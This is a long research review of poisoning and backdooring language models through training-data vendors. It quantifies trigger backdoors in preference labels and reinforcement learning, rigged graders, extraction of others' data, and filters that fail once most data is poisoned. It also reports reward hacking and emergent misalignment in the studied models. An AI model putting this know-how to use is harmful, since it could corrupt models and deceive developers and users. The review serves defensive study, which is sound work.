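Rando and Tramèr studied a hostile worker who labels preference data. Corrupting 212 of about 42,500 pairs of answers, or 0.5 percent, reduced a reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer from 73 to 42.5 percent when a trigger was present. With 5 percent corrupted, accuracy fell to 28 percent. Without the trigger, it stayed at about 74 percent.

The 5 percent needed to corrupt the finished assistant comes to some 2,100 pairs. Three percent was enough when the attacker concentrated on one topic, murder, or when reinforcement learning made two passes over the prompts instead of one. (Two passes at 3 percent still produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5 percent, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts in total.)

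Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning rates as high as 5 percent might be impractical. They probably are for one annotator, who would have to write 2,100 prompts unnoticed, but a vendor that holds the entire labelling contract could easily reach that rate. The vendor would still depend on nobody checking the labels and on the developer reusing the same prompts for reinforcement learning, as the experiment assumed.

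A reward model's training objective helps to explain when a vendor needs a majority of the labels. For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the score of the answer labelled better, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ turns the gap into a probability. Suppose honest annotators would always prefer the safer answer in a certain kind of comparison, and an attacker flips a fraction f of those labels. The loss is then lowest when the safer answer leads by

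d = ln[(1 − f) / f]

If the attacker flips 5 percent, the safer answer still leads by 2.9. At 50 percent the two are tied, and at 90 percent the harmful answer leads by 2.2.

If the vendor uses a secret trigger, it labels every comparison that contains the trigger, so its share of the labels, f, is 100 percent for those comparisons even if it is tiny overall. A real reward model also generalises from similar prompts without the trigger, which is presumably why the attack takes hundreds of examples rather than a handful. As with Phantom Transfer, a constant bias, such as favouring one brand of insulin, is harder to teach because honest annotators label the same comparisons and the vendor would need to outnumber them.

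### Ten poems in a thousand examples

*PoisonForge* tested poisoned demonstrations from a vendor-like attacker who wants a model to slip a chosen word into one kind of writing. Ten poisoned examples were added to 1,000 ordinary ones from 20 tasks. In the main test, each poisoned example asked for a poem on a given title, and the answer mentioned an animal, a place, a year or a famous person. An ordinary request for a poem was the trigger, so the attack didn't need a secret one.

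The team tried 16 versions of the attack on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. With the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 mentioned the target in more than 70 percent of new poems, with a high of 91.5 percent. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1 percent. The average over all versions was 38.8 percent, which is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without trying many designs. On unrelated tasks, the models mentioned the target in about half a percent of answers, and their scores on three standard tests barely changed.

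The models sometimes learned a general rule. In one version, the ten poems contained only seven different years, yet the models used an average of 39, and 82 percent of the years they wrote were not in the poisoned data. But with people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

Only 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, but the attacker wrote every example of the poetry task, because none of the 1,000 ordinary examples came from it. A developer would be in the same position if it bought all of its material on one subject from one vendor. The experiment doesn't show how well ten poisoned poems would work among a few hundred clean ones.

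The results also depended on choices the buyer makes. The average success rate was 43.1 percent with LoRA but 4.7 percent when the team trained all the weights. The full training used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain some of the gap. Training the models to predict the instructions as well as the answers cut the success rate from 38.6 to 17.7 percent. On two other writing tasks, where the prompt gave the model more material, the average success rates were 22 and 12.3 percent.

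### Selling to two stages

When researchers test each stage separately, every attacker looks negligible, so the tests underestimate what attackers at several stages can do together. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion."

The illusion is clearest when the developer trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning. Corrupting only the supervised data failed because clean preference training suppresses the backdoor. Corrupting only the preference data, even 5 percent of the pairs, had almost no effect. Corrupting 5 percent of the pairs and 2 percent of the refusals together produced a working backdoor in the larger models, although the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted it.

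The failure of 5 percent poisoning alone seems hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's result. One difference is that they also used the poisoned conversations for supervised training, though they report that their attack works without this.

"Illusion" is a rather strong word for DPO, because poisoning the preference data alone worked well enough. On the smallest model, corrupting 1.5 percent of the pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8 percent, and corrupting 2 percent gave 100 percent. Splitting the poison between the two stages worked equally well with fewer corrupted examples. If the team used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the public set, the split attack needed about 22 corrupted refusals and 425 pairs, compared with about 640 pairs for the slightly weaker 1.5 percent attack on DPO alone.

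These combined attacks used the same trigger at both stages. When two independent attackers used different triggers, neither helped the other much. A clean reward model scored the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, giving lower scores to more harmful answers. After supervised training and DPO, both poisoned, the average score was 1.14 with no trigger, 0.44 with the supervised attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the preference attacker's. Two unconnected vendors are therefore less worrying than one vendor that sells both demonstrations and preference labels, as the large suppliers can.

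A trusted training stage between two poisoned ones helps. After clean DPO suppressed the backdoor from the supervised data, a poisoned reward model at the third stage did not bring it back. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into the third stage.

### Owning the task and the score

Sanderson and colleagues excluded one popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from their experiments. They considered it robust against poisoned preference data because a fixed rule scores the answers, so there are no outside labels to corrupt. That reasoning doesn't apply if the developer buys the rule from a vendor.

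In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times. An attempt with score r gets the weight

A = (r − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

and training makes attempts with positive weights more likely. Say a model makes eight equally good attempts at a purchasing task, and two of them happen to recommend a particular supplier. A corrupt grader gives those two 1.00 and the others 0.99. The weights are then +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as if the scores had been 1 and 0. A buyer who looked only at the average score, 99 percent, would see nothing wrong. In practice the attempts would also differ in quality, and those larger differences could drown out a one-point bonus. Versions of the method that skip the division are less sensitive to it too.

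An attacker can plant a backdoor through this kind of training without tampering with the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, and left the program that checked the solutions unchanged. In the poisoned tasks, the model earned the reward for a correct solution only if it also complied with a harmful request.

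Across five models and three subjects, the trained models gave harmful answers to between 60.5 and 76.3 percent of triggered requests, compared with 9 to 25 percent for the original models. Guo and colleagues found that models which usually refuse occasionally comply if asked enough times. Reinforcement learning can then make these rare answers more common.

They also trained models on the 200 poisoned tasks alone, which raised the poison rate from about 2 to 100 percent without changing the poison count. Attack success hardly changed, so the clean data had not protected against this backdoor. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, attack success was slightly higher with the clean problems included, by at most 3.8 points.

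A vendor can plant a backdoor through the simulated environment alone. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack in which a malicious simulator does this without changing the rewards or having access to them, and the behaviour carried over to a real robot. The experiment didn't involve language models, but it suggests that a developer who buys a simulated workplace may be vulnerable even if it writes its own grader.

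None of these experiments measured the most direct attack, in which a vendor delivers a language-model environment with a grader deliberately designed to reward the wrong behavior. The buyer might mistake such a grader for poor workmanship. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories, who named reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly, as a leading concern. They also heard that suppliers struggle to maintain quality as they hire more people to build tasks. One bad grader is weak evidence of sabotage, because graders built in good faith also reward the wrong behavior by accident.

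### Getting other people's data out

A contributor may want to steal the rest of the dataset instead of changing the model's behaviour. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested this with 5,040 honest records on mathematics or programming and, by default, 100 malicious ones, about 2 percent of the set. The malicious records taught the model to produce questions when given a topic. The attacker then asked the trained model for questions on about 400 topics, an average of 100 times each, and some of the questions it produced were ones that other contributors had written.

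The attack worked with even fewer records. With 50, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reproduced 8.84 percent of the honest questions nearly word for word (roughly 445 questions), up from 2.38 percent (roughly 120). For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the other dataset, the share rose from 1.90 to 5.85 percent. The best filter had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean it caught every malicious record and flagged no others.

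The main experiments trained the models to predict the questions as well as the answers, which probably makes the questions easier to extract. Many developers train only on the answers.

Extracting the training data makes sense for a vendor that supplied a small share of it and wants a competitor's expert questions or the buyer's private records. A vendor that wrote the whole set would gain nothing, because it already has the data.

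### What has happened at vendors so far

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning a language model's post-training data through a vendor. The known incidents mostly involve theft.

The largest incident involved Mercor. In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The versions were online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was among thousands of affected companies. An extortion gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. News reports used the word "poisoned" to describe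 the software library and don't mention any change to training data.

The theft may still help someone poison training data later. The Next Web reports that it may have exposed how laboratories select data and instruct annotators. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

Vendors that don't write training data can also be weak points. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three companies involved the same security-testing vendor. In October 2026, intruders broke into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and reached datasets and billing records (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

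The Fireworks case did lead to tampering, though with software. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks an access key to stored records of its coding agents' work. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that passwords or keys left in those records led to a tampered extension in Cursor's software marketplace.

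## Does a higher poison rate make a stronger attack?

A customer, compromised teacher or vendor that writes the whole training set can choose any poison rate up to 100 percent. More poison makes some attacks stronger, but for many backdoors the rate hardly matters once the set contains enough malicious examples. In some experiments, training on poison alone did nothing, while training on the same poison mixed with clean data planted a working backdoor.

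These experiments are easy to misread because changing the poison rate also changes the number of poisoned examples, the amount of clean data, or both. Suppose a researcher raises the rate in a set of 10,000 examples from 1 to 50 percent. The poison count also rises, from 100 to 5,000, so either increase could explain a stronger attack. To tell them apart, the researcher has to keep the count fixed and change the amount of clean data, or keep the rate fixed and enlarge the whole set. A larger set also means more training steps, unless the researcher corrects for that.

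### Backdoors that need a certain number of examples

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse other harmful requests. Each training set mixed poisoned examples with refused harmful requests and ordinary instructions. When they held the number of poisoned examples fixed and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack success rate barely changed.

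They also fitted a formula to these results. With P for the poison count and N for the size of the set,

attack success = 0.86 × N^(−(0.86^P))

To reach 80 percent success, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The poison rate falls from 3 percent to 0.034 percent, and the attacker needs four more examples. (Many other curves would fit the same data, as the team points out, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.)

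GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team tuned through OpenAI's API, needed more poisoned examples than Llama, but the amount of clean data made just as little difference. A second backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. Its success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Training settings mattered much more than the size of the set. In the sets of 1,000, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

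We can't draw conclusions about a set that is mostly poison from the experiments with harmful requests. For every poisoned example, the team added a harmful request with a refusal, so the poison rate never went above 50 percent. The model can also learn from those refusals, unlike from ordinary clean data, that the trigger separates the requests it should obey from the ones it should refuse. The German backdoor data had no such refusals, but the poison rate in the learning-rate test went no higher than 18 percent.

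A pretraining experiment hints that a high poison rate can waste poisoned examples. Researchers resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied the share of poison from 10 to 50 percent in each poisoned batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. When that share was higher, the attack needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success. The researchers suspect that the attack needs a certain number of updates that include poison. With their batches of 1,024 examples, about 1,000 poisoned examples are enough for ten such updates at 10 percent poison, but only two at 50 percent.

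Clean data did little to weaken the backdoor when mixed with the poison, but it had a large effect when it came afterward. When the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, attack success fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested poison rates as high as 80 percent in *SilentCall*. When a trigger is present, their backdoor makes an agent add a malicious command to the one the user asked for. They assume an attacker who controls all of the training and publishes the finished model, but in this test they varied only the data. They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones.

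No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even at a poison rate of 49 percent. Success became common with about 1,000 or more. Near the boundary, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 percent.

The benign examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor ran the malicious command on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 such models stayed at or below 2 percent. An attacker who wants a secret backdoor would therefore do worse with 80 percent poisoned data than with 50 percent, because an ordinary test without the trigger could expose it.

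Results for other backdoors also suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the poison rate. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested a backdoor on Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, with training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples throughout. The reinforcement-learning backdoor of Guo and colleagues worked about as well with 200 poisoned tasks alone as with the same 200 mixed into thousands of clean ones.

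But the number of poisoned documents needed seems to depend heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were plenty for a backdoor that made models write gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attempt to plant a more complicated behaviour, tool misuse, in a 4-billion-parameter model by poisoning its pretraining data. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor fired on about 1 percent of tasks after later training, even with 32 attempts allowed at each task. With ten times the poison rate, it fired on about 20 percent. These tool-misuse results come from single runs.

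Attack strength also depends on which examples the attacker picks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fixed the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples, and drew different poisoned examples from the same pool. Attack success ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Testing a random selection can therefore badly underestimate what a careful attacker could do with the same number of examples.

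### Preferences that clean data weakens

An attack that passes on a teacher's general preference can need a much higher poison rate. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in 2025 that subliminal learning almost disappeared when 25 percent of the data came from an unbiased teacher. (Schrodi also co-wrote *Homeopathic Learning*.) A poison rate of 75 percent was too low for that attack, whereas the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo needed less than a tenth of a percent.

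Replacing a quarter of the data also removes a quarter of the poison, so this result doesn't by itself show that the percentage is what matters. Draganov and colleagues provide better evidence in the Phantom Transfer experiment, where they enlarged a dataset without changing its poison rate and got no stronger effect.

Clean data should weaken a preference that has no trigger, but simple averaging predicts a much smaller loss than Schrodi's team found. Suppose a teacher model that favors owls writes a certain number 30 percent of the time and an unbiased teacher writes it 20 percent of the time. A student that learned perfectly from a mix with 75 percent poison would write it 27.5 percent of the time, preserving three-quarters of the difference. If the preference still vanishes from the student's answers, a plausible reason is that a shift must reach a certain size before it changes which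 animal the student names.

### Thresholds, and tests that create them

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) report a sudden jump of this sort. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small, old model, to agree with users' false statements, and had it write sequences of random numbers. They trained another copy, the student, to correct such statements, then fine-tuned versions of it on 100 to 8,000 of the number sequences.

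At about 250 sequences, the student gave sycophantic answers about 94 percent of the time, an increase of more than 50 percentage points. With more sequences, the sycophancy rate stayed within roughly ten points of that level. The paper calls this a phase transition.

Every one of these sets was 100 percent poisoned, so that threshold is a number of poisoned sequences, not a poison rate, and it doesn't show how the student would respond to a set that was half clean. The jump could also be less sudden than it looks, because no sizes were tested between the smallest set, with 100 sequences, and the next, with 250. The scoring is another weakness, because a small text-similarity model decided whether an answer was sycophantic, and an answer that agrees with a false claim can share most of its words with one that corrects it.

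Work on emergent misalignment does vary the poison rate. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed the insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures from 0 to 100 percent code. They asked each model a set of open questions, such as how to make money quickly. Then they asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned:

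| Insecure code in the training set | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, code format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only ordinary questions would conclude that the attack needs a poison rate above 90 percent. When the questions used the code format, most of the effect appeared at 20 percent, at least in GPT-4o, and some misalignment appeared even at 5 percent. The clean conversations mostly limited where the misbehaviour appeared.

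Some questions also showed odd patterns that are not visible in the averages. Under the code format, misalignment on some questions peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, while on others it appeared abruptly above a certain share. The team trained six models at each of 20, 50 and 90 percent insecure code and found that the peaks were larger than chance would explain.

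Much the same thing happened when the clean data closely resembled the poison. The team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7 percent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip.

A gradual change inside a model can also appear as a threshold in its behavior. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that OpenAI's researchers call a "toxic persona", which is more active in misaligned models. The feature became more active when as little as 5 percent of the training data was incorrect, and its activity grew with that percentage.

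The poison rate affects a model's competence differently from its broader alignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) covers GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about coding, finance, health and law. When 10 to 25 percent of the answers were wrong, the models did much worse in those subjects but did not become broadly misaligned. Performance recovered consistently only when at least half of the data was correct. An attacker who wants a model to give bad medical advice might therefore need less poison than one who wants a model that is hostile in general.

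Whether more poison strengthens or weakens an attack can depend on the particular examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that deleting 20 percent of the malicious examples from a training set could lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones the researchers deleted.

### When pure poison does nothing

Clarke and colleagues found attacks for which a poison rate of 100 percent is one of the worst an attacker could choose. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

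In the main experiment, the teacher was a Qwen3-8B model instructed to answer only in German. A user called Michael asked it to continue number sequences, and it replied with lists of numbers that contained no German. These were the poisoned examples. The same model, without the instruction, wrote the clean examples for users with other names or no name. The team trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, then gave it ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story, with and without the name Michael.

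With 30,000 examples in total, students answered Michael in German 0 percent of the time when the examples were all clean or all poisoned, but 58.7 percent of the time at a poison rate of 30 percent. The exact peak is uncertain, because in a second set of runs with newly generated data, the highest average was 46 percent, at a poison rate of 35 percent. In both sets, the share of German answers rose and then fell as the poison rate increased.

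The team also varied the poison rate while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed at 5,000. A student trained on those examples alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 clean examples, which reduced the poison rate to under 5 percent, the student answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Neither the extra training steps nor the larger dataset explains the difference. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned examples for just as many steps still gave 0 percent, and training on 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones never gave more than 4 percent.

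The effect also occurred without a teacher that passes on a trait through numbers. In one experiment, the poisoned examples answered Michael's requests for a bird species with names from an 1838 book that have since gone out of use. Earlier work had shown that such names can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. The clean examples answered other users with names from the same book that are still current. Another experiment used a small image classifier, with poisoned digits that carried a white patch and the wrong label. The table gives results with the trigger present:

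| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 5,000 | 0% | 72.0% (100,000 clean) |
| Qwen3-8B talks like the 19th century | 600 | 8.1% | 71.9% (20,000 clean) |
| Gemma-3-4B talks like the 19th century | 600 | at most 10% | 77.3% (20,000 clean) |
| Classifier reads other digits as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 60.5% (9,000 clean) |

The bird figures are probably too high. A model judged the answers, and when a person checked 220 answers it had flagged in one group of runs, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent 19th-century character. The others mostly contained scattered archaic phrases. But those phrases also appeared only when the prompt named Michael, so the backdoor seems real.

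A harmful version used reward hacking. Each poisoned example showed an assistant gaming its score on a trivial task, under a system prompt that made passing the grading its only goal. (Developers sometimes use such prompts in a technique called inoculation prompting, hoping the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it.) The clean examples were normal answers under a normal prompt. Every set had 970 examples.

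Students trained only on the poison gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time under the grading prompt, against 4.3 percent for the untrained model. Students trained at a poison rate of 20 percent did so 15.7 percent of the time. One answer told a user not to seek help for a four-year-old who might have swallowed a button battery. Under the normal prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5 percent. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, but a developer who tested the poisoned examples alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

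A stronger result came from a teacher trained to be misaligned only when the user was Michael. Students trained on 300,000 number sequences that this teacher generated for Michael gave him misaligned answers 13.5 percent of the time. Mixing in the teacher's sequences for other users raised that rate to 74.6 percent at the best poison rate, while mixing in clean sequences from the original model instead raised it to 33.6 percent.

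The clean examples therefore have to look like the poisoned ones, without the trigger and the trait. In the German experiment, replacing the clean number sequences with general instructions reduced the effect to zero, and general instructions barely helped in the bird-name experiment either. An attacker who writes the whole set can easily supply both kinds of example. A developer could also supply the clean ones by accident, by combining a tampered delivery with untampered data for the same task.

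Enough poison can sometimes work without any clean data, though this was inefficient with Gemma-3-4B. The model didn't learn to answer in German from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, even after fifty passes over them. With 50,000, it did so in 10 to 30 percent of its answers to Michael by the end of training. With 100,000, the range was 54 to 84 percent, and with 200,000 it was 100 percent. The team found no sign of this inefficiency with a dataset of risky financial advice, which made students misaligned with or without clean data.

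Too little poison also fails. With 100,000 clean examples, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen, 500 worked in only some runs, and 1,500 produced German in 70 percent of answers. The minimum seemed to be about one poisoned example per batch, but that can't be a general rule. Souly's team used batches of 32, so 100 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000 would appear in only about one of every 31 batches.

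### Why clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Each poisoned example has two features that could account for the trait: the task (continuing a number sequence) and the trigger (the name Michael). They always occur together, so the poisoned data can't show which one is responsible.

Suppose the model represents the task three times as strongly as the trigger, with values of 3 and 1, and the full trait counts as 1. To fit the poisoned examples, the student needs weights that satisfy

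3 × (task weight) + 1 × (trigger weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights do. Training tends to favour small changes, which the regression represents by preferring the pair with the smallest sum of squares:

| Task weight | Trigger weight | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.333 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last pair is the smallest possible. The student links nine-tenths of the trait to the task and one-tenth to the trigger. When Michael then asks for a short story, the task feature is absent, so the student shows only 0.1 of the trait, which may be too little to affect its answer.

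A clean example has the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, so fitting it requires 3 × (task weight) = 0. With many clean examples, the task weight falls towards 0, and the trigger weight has to rise towards 1 to fit the poisoned ones. The trigger name alone is then enough to bring out the trait.

The full model has a penalty that keeps the student close to where it started. The penalty works like a extra examples that contain only the task and c extra examples that contain only the trigger, none of which show the trait. If P is the poison count, C the number of clean examples and q how closely they match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, then the share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger is

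L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

A task feature three times as strong makes c nine times a. Take a = 100 and c = 900, chosen only for illustration, with 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean ones:

| Clean examples | L |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 0.84 |

If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.10 however much clean data there is. The number of poisoned examples also limits L. With 500 poisoned examples instead of 5,000, L can't go above 0.36 even with unlimited clean data. For a training set of fixed size, the best poison rate is about 50 percent when the clean examples match perfectly, and lower when they match less well.

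The models' internal activations provide some evidence for this. The team measured how far training had moved a student's activations in the direction associated with answering in German. Training only on poison moved them a little, whether the prompt named Michael or someone else. Training on the mixture moved them six times as far when the prompt named Michael, and hardly at all in that direction when it didn't.

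But the model is too simple. It predicts that no amount of pure poison works, which is wrong for Gemma. It also predicts that adding both poisoned and clean examples strengthens the backdoor, but with the misaligned teacher, 150,000 of each gave a misalignment rate of 26 percent, while about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean examples gave 70 percent.

The idea may still help reconcile these results with those of Pallakonda and colleagues, whose agents became too active when most of the training data was poisoned. In both cases, a model with too few clean examples could have tied the behaviour to the task instead of the trigger. Pallakonda's team tested its agents on the same kind of task as in training, so the malicious command appeared without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained on number sequences and tested on conversation, so the German didn't appear at all.

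Both things happened in the image classifier, where the poisoned digits were all between 0 and 4. Without clean examples of those digits, the classifier read 83.5 percent of them as a 7 even when they were unpatched, so the behaviour mostly no longer needed the trigger. Yet it read only 9.8 percent of patched digits outside that range as a 7. A tester could have called the attack too obvious or a failure, depending on which digits they tried.

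This may also explain why the poison rate mattered so little in Souly and colleagues' experiments with harmful requests. Each of their datasets already contained one refused request for every poisoned one, so the model always had the contrast it needed. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment without the refusals.

### Which attacks follow which pattern

The table matches each pattern to what the attacker is trying to achieve. Several rows rest on a single study.

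| Attacker's goal | Effect of a higher poison rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor whose behaviour is visible in the poisoned examples | Little, once the count is high enough | Several studies, including Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues. Only the latter show the backdoor escaping its trigger above 50 percent |
| A general preference, passed on by a teacher through harmless-looking data | Stronger, because clean data weakens it | One study of each kind of transfer: Schrodi and colleagues for subliminal learning, Draganov and colleagues for Phantom Transfer |
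| Sycophancy, passed on through numbers | Unknown. In fully poisoned sets, a jump by about 250 examples | One study of GPT-2, by Vir and Bhatnagar |
| Broad misalignment from narrow bad examples | Little on ordinary questions up to 90 percent, but strong from 20 percent or less when the prompt resembles the training data | Mainly one team, Dubiński and colleagues, with two GPT models |
| A backdoor planted through preference labels | A threshold near 5 percent for the finished assistant | One study, by Rando and Tramèr; later work on other pipelines found different thresholds |
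| A backdoor whose behaviour the poisoned examples don't show | Strongest at low or middling rates, and often absent at 100 percent | One study, by Clarke and colleagues, with several behaviours but only two small language models |
| A model that obeys harmful requests without a trigger | Attacks worked at 2 and at 100 percent, but in separate experiments that don't allow a comparison | Bowen and colleagues at 2 percent, Qi and colleagues at 100 percent |

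## Which filters and training defences fail when most examples are poisoned?

A higher poison rate can make a good filter useless, though it doesn't always help the attacker. Many filters look for examples that differ from the rest, which only works if the rest are clean. Other defences compare the data with something the defender trusts, such as a safe starting model or a few good answers, and some of these have still worked when 90 percent of the training examples were harmful.

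### Why one half is a limit

An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must corrupt to push the estimate as far from the truth as they like. Suppose 100 people report the weight of a 70-kilogram crate. A single report of a billion kilograms ruins the average, so the average has a breakdown point of practically zero. The median, or middle value, still falls among the honest reports when 49 people report a billion kilograms, but it fails when 50 or more do.

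No cleverer estimate can get past one half if it has only the reports to go on. If 50 reports say about 70 kilograms and 50 say about 700, the data would look exactly the same if the honest and dishonest groups swapped places. Any rule that picks the right answer in one case picks the wrong one in the other. (Somebody who has lifted the crate would know at once, which is why outside knowledge matters so much below.)

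The reward model in the vendor example reached the same limit when the attacker flipped half of the labels. For a backdoor, only the examples that contain the trigger count towards that half, so a clean majority across the whole dataset gives little protection.

### Filters that remove the odd ones out

Spectral signatures, a filter that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, takes a vector of activations for each example from a model trained on the suspect data. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the examples vary most, and removes those farthest from the average along it. In a classifier, it does this separately for each label.

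A simplified calculation shows where this goes wrong. Let ε be the poison rate and D the distance between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. The overall average lies a fraction ε of the way from the clean group to the poisoned group, so, ignoring the spread within each group,

- a clean example lies εD from the average
- a poisoned example lies (1 − ε)D from the average

The filter ranks examples by the square of this distance. At a poison rate of 5 percent, a poisoned example scores 361 times as high as a clean one. At 50 percent, they score the same. At 90 percent, a clean example scores 81 times as high as a poisoned one, so the filter removes the clean data and keeps the poison.

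Activation clustering, another defence from 2018, sorts the activations for each label into two groups and typically treats the smaller one as suspicious. When most examples are poisoned, it may still separate the groups perfectly but flag the clean one. A person who reads a few examples from each group could catch this if the poison is visible. That wouldn't help against Phantom Transfer. Four of the 11 defences there looked for unusual examples, but a compromised teacher had written every example in the sets they searched, so there was no clean group to find.

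### Votes that run out

Some defences come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change the model's answer. In the partition method, the defender splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each added poisoned example lands in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 900 to 100, an attacker has to change at least 400 votes to force a tie, so the proof covers up to 399 added examples.

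When k models are each trained on a separate part of the data and vote on the output, the defence tolerates slightly fewer than k/2 poisoned examples at best, when the vote is unanimous. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 models, the limit is 499 examples, or about 5 percent. Splitting the data into more parts would raise the limit but leave each model less data to learn from. With one example per model, the limit approaches half the dataset.

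This is expensive with language models. A developer who fine-tunes 50 models gets a certificate for at most 24 poisoned examples, no matter how large the dataset is, and it isn't obvious how to take a vote among 50 different essays. Splitting the data might still help when there are more than 24, because each model trains on only a share of them. If 250 poisoned examples are spread evenly over 50 parts, each model trains on five, which is probably too few for most of the backdoors described earlier. But if 9,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, each model trains on 180 poisoned examples out of 200.

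### Learning from a clean minority

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) shows that when clean examples are in the minority, an algorithm can often still recover a short list of answers that includes a good one, although it can't identify which one that is. This is called list-decodable learning.

If only 10 of the 100 reports about the crate are honest, the attacker can use the other 90 to create nine false weights, each backed by ten people. Nobody can tell from the reports which group is honest, but there are only about ten weights to consider, and one of them is close to the true weight of 70 kilograms. A single trustworthy weighing is then enough to identify it.

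In general, if a fraction α of the data is clean, the list needs about 1/α candidates. The error also grows as α shrinks, roughly in proportion to the spread of the clean data divided by √α. The defender needs much less trusted data to choose from the list than to learn the answer from scratch.

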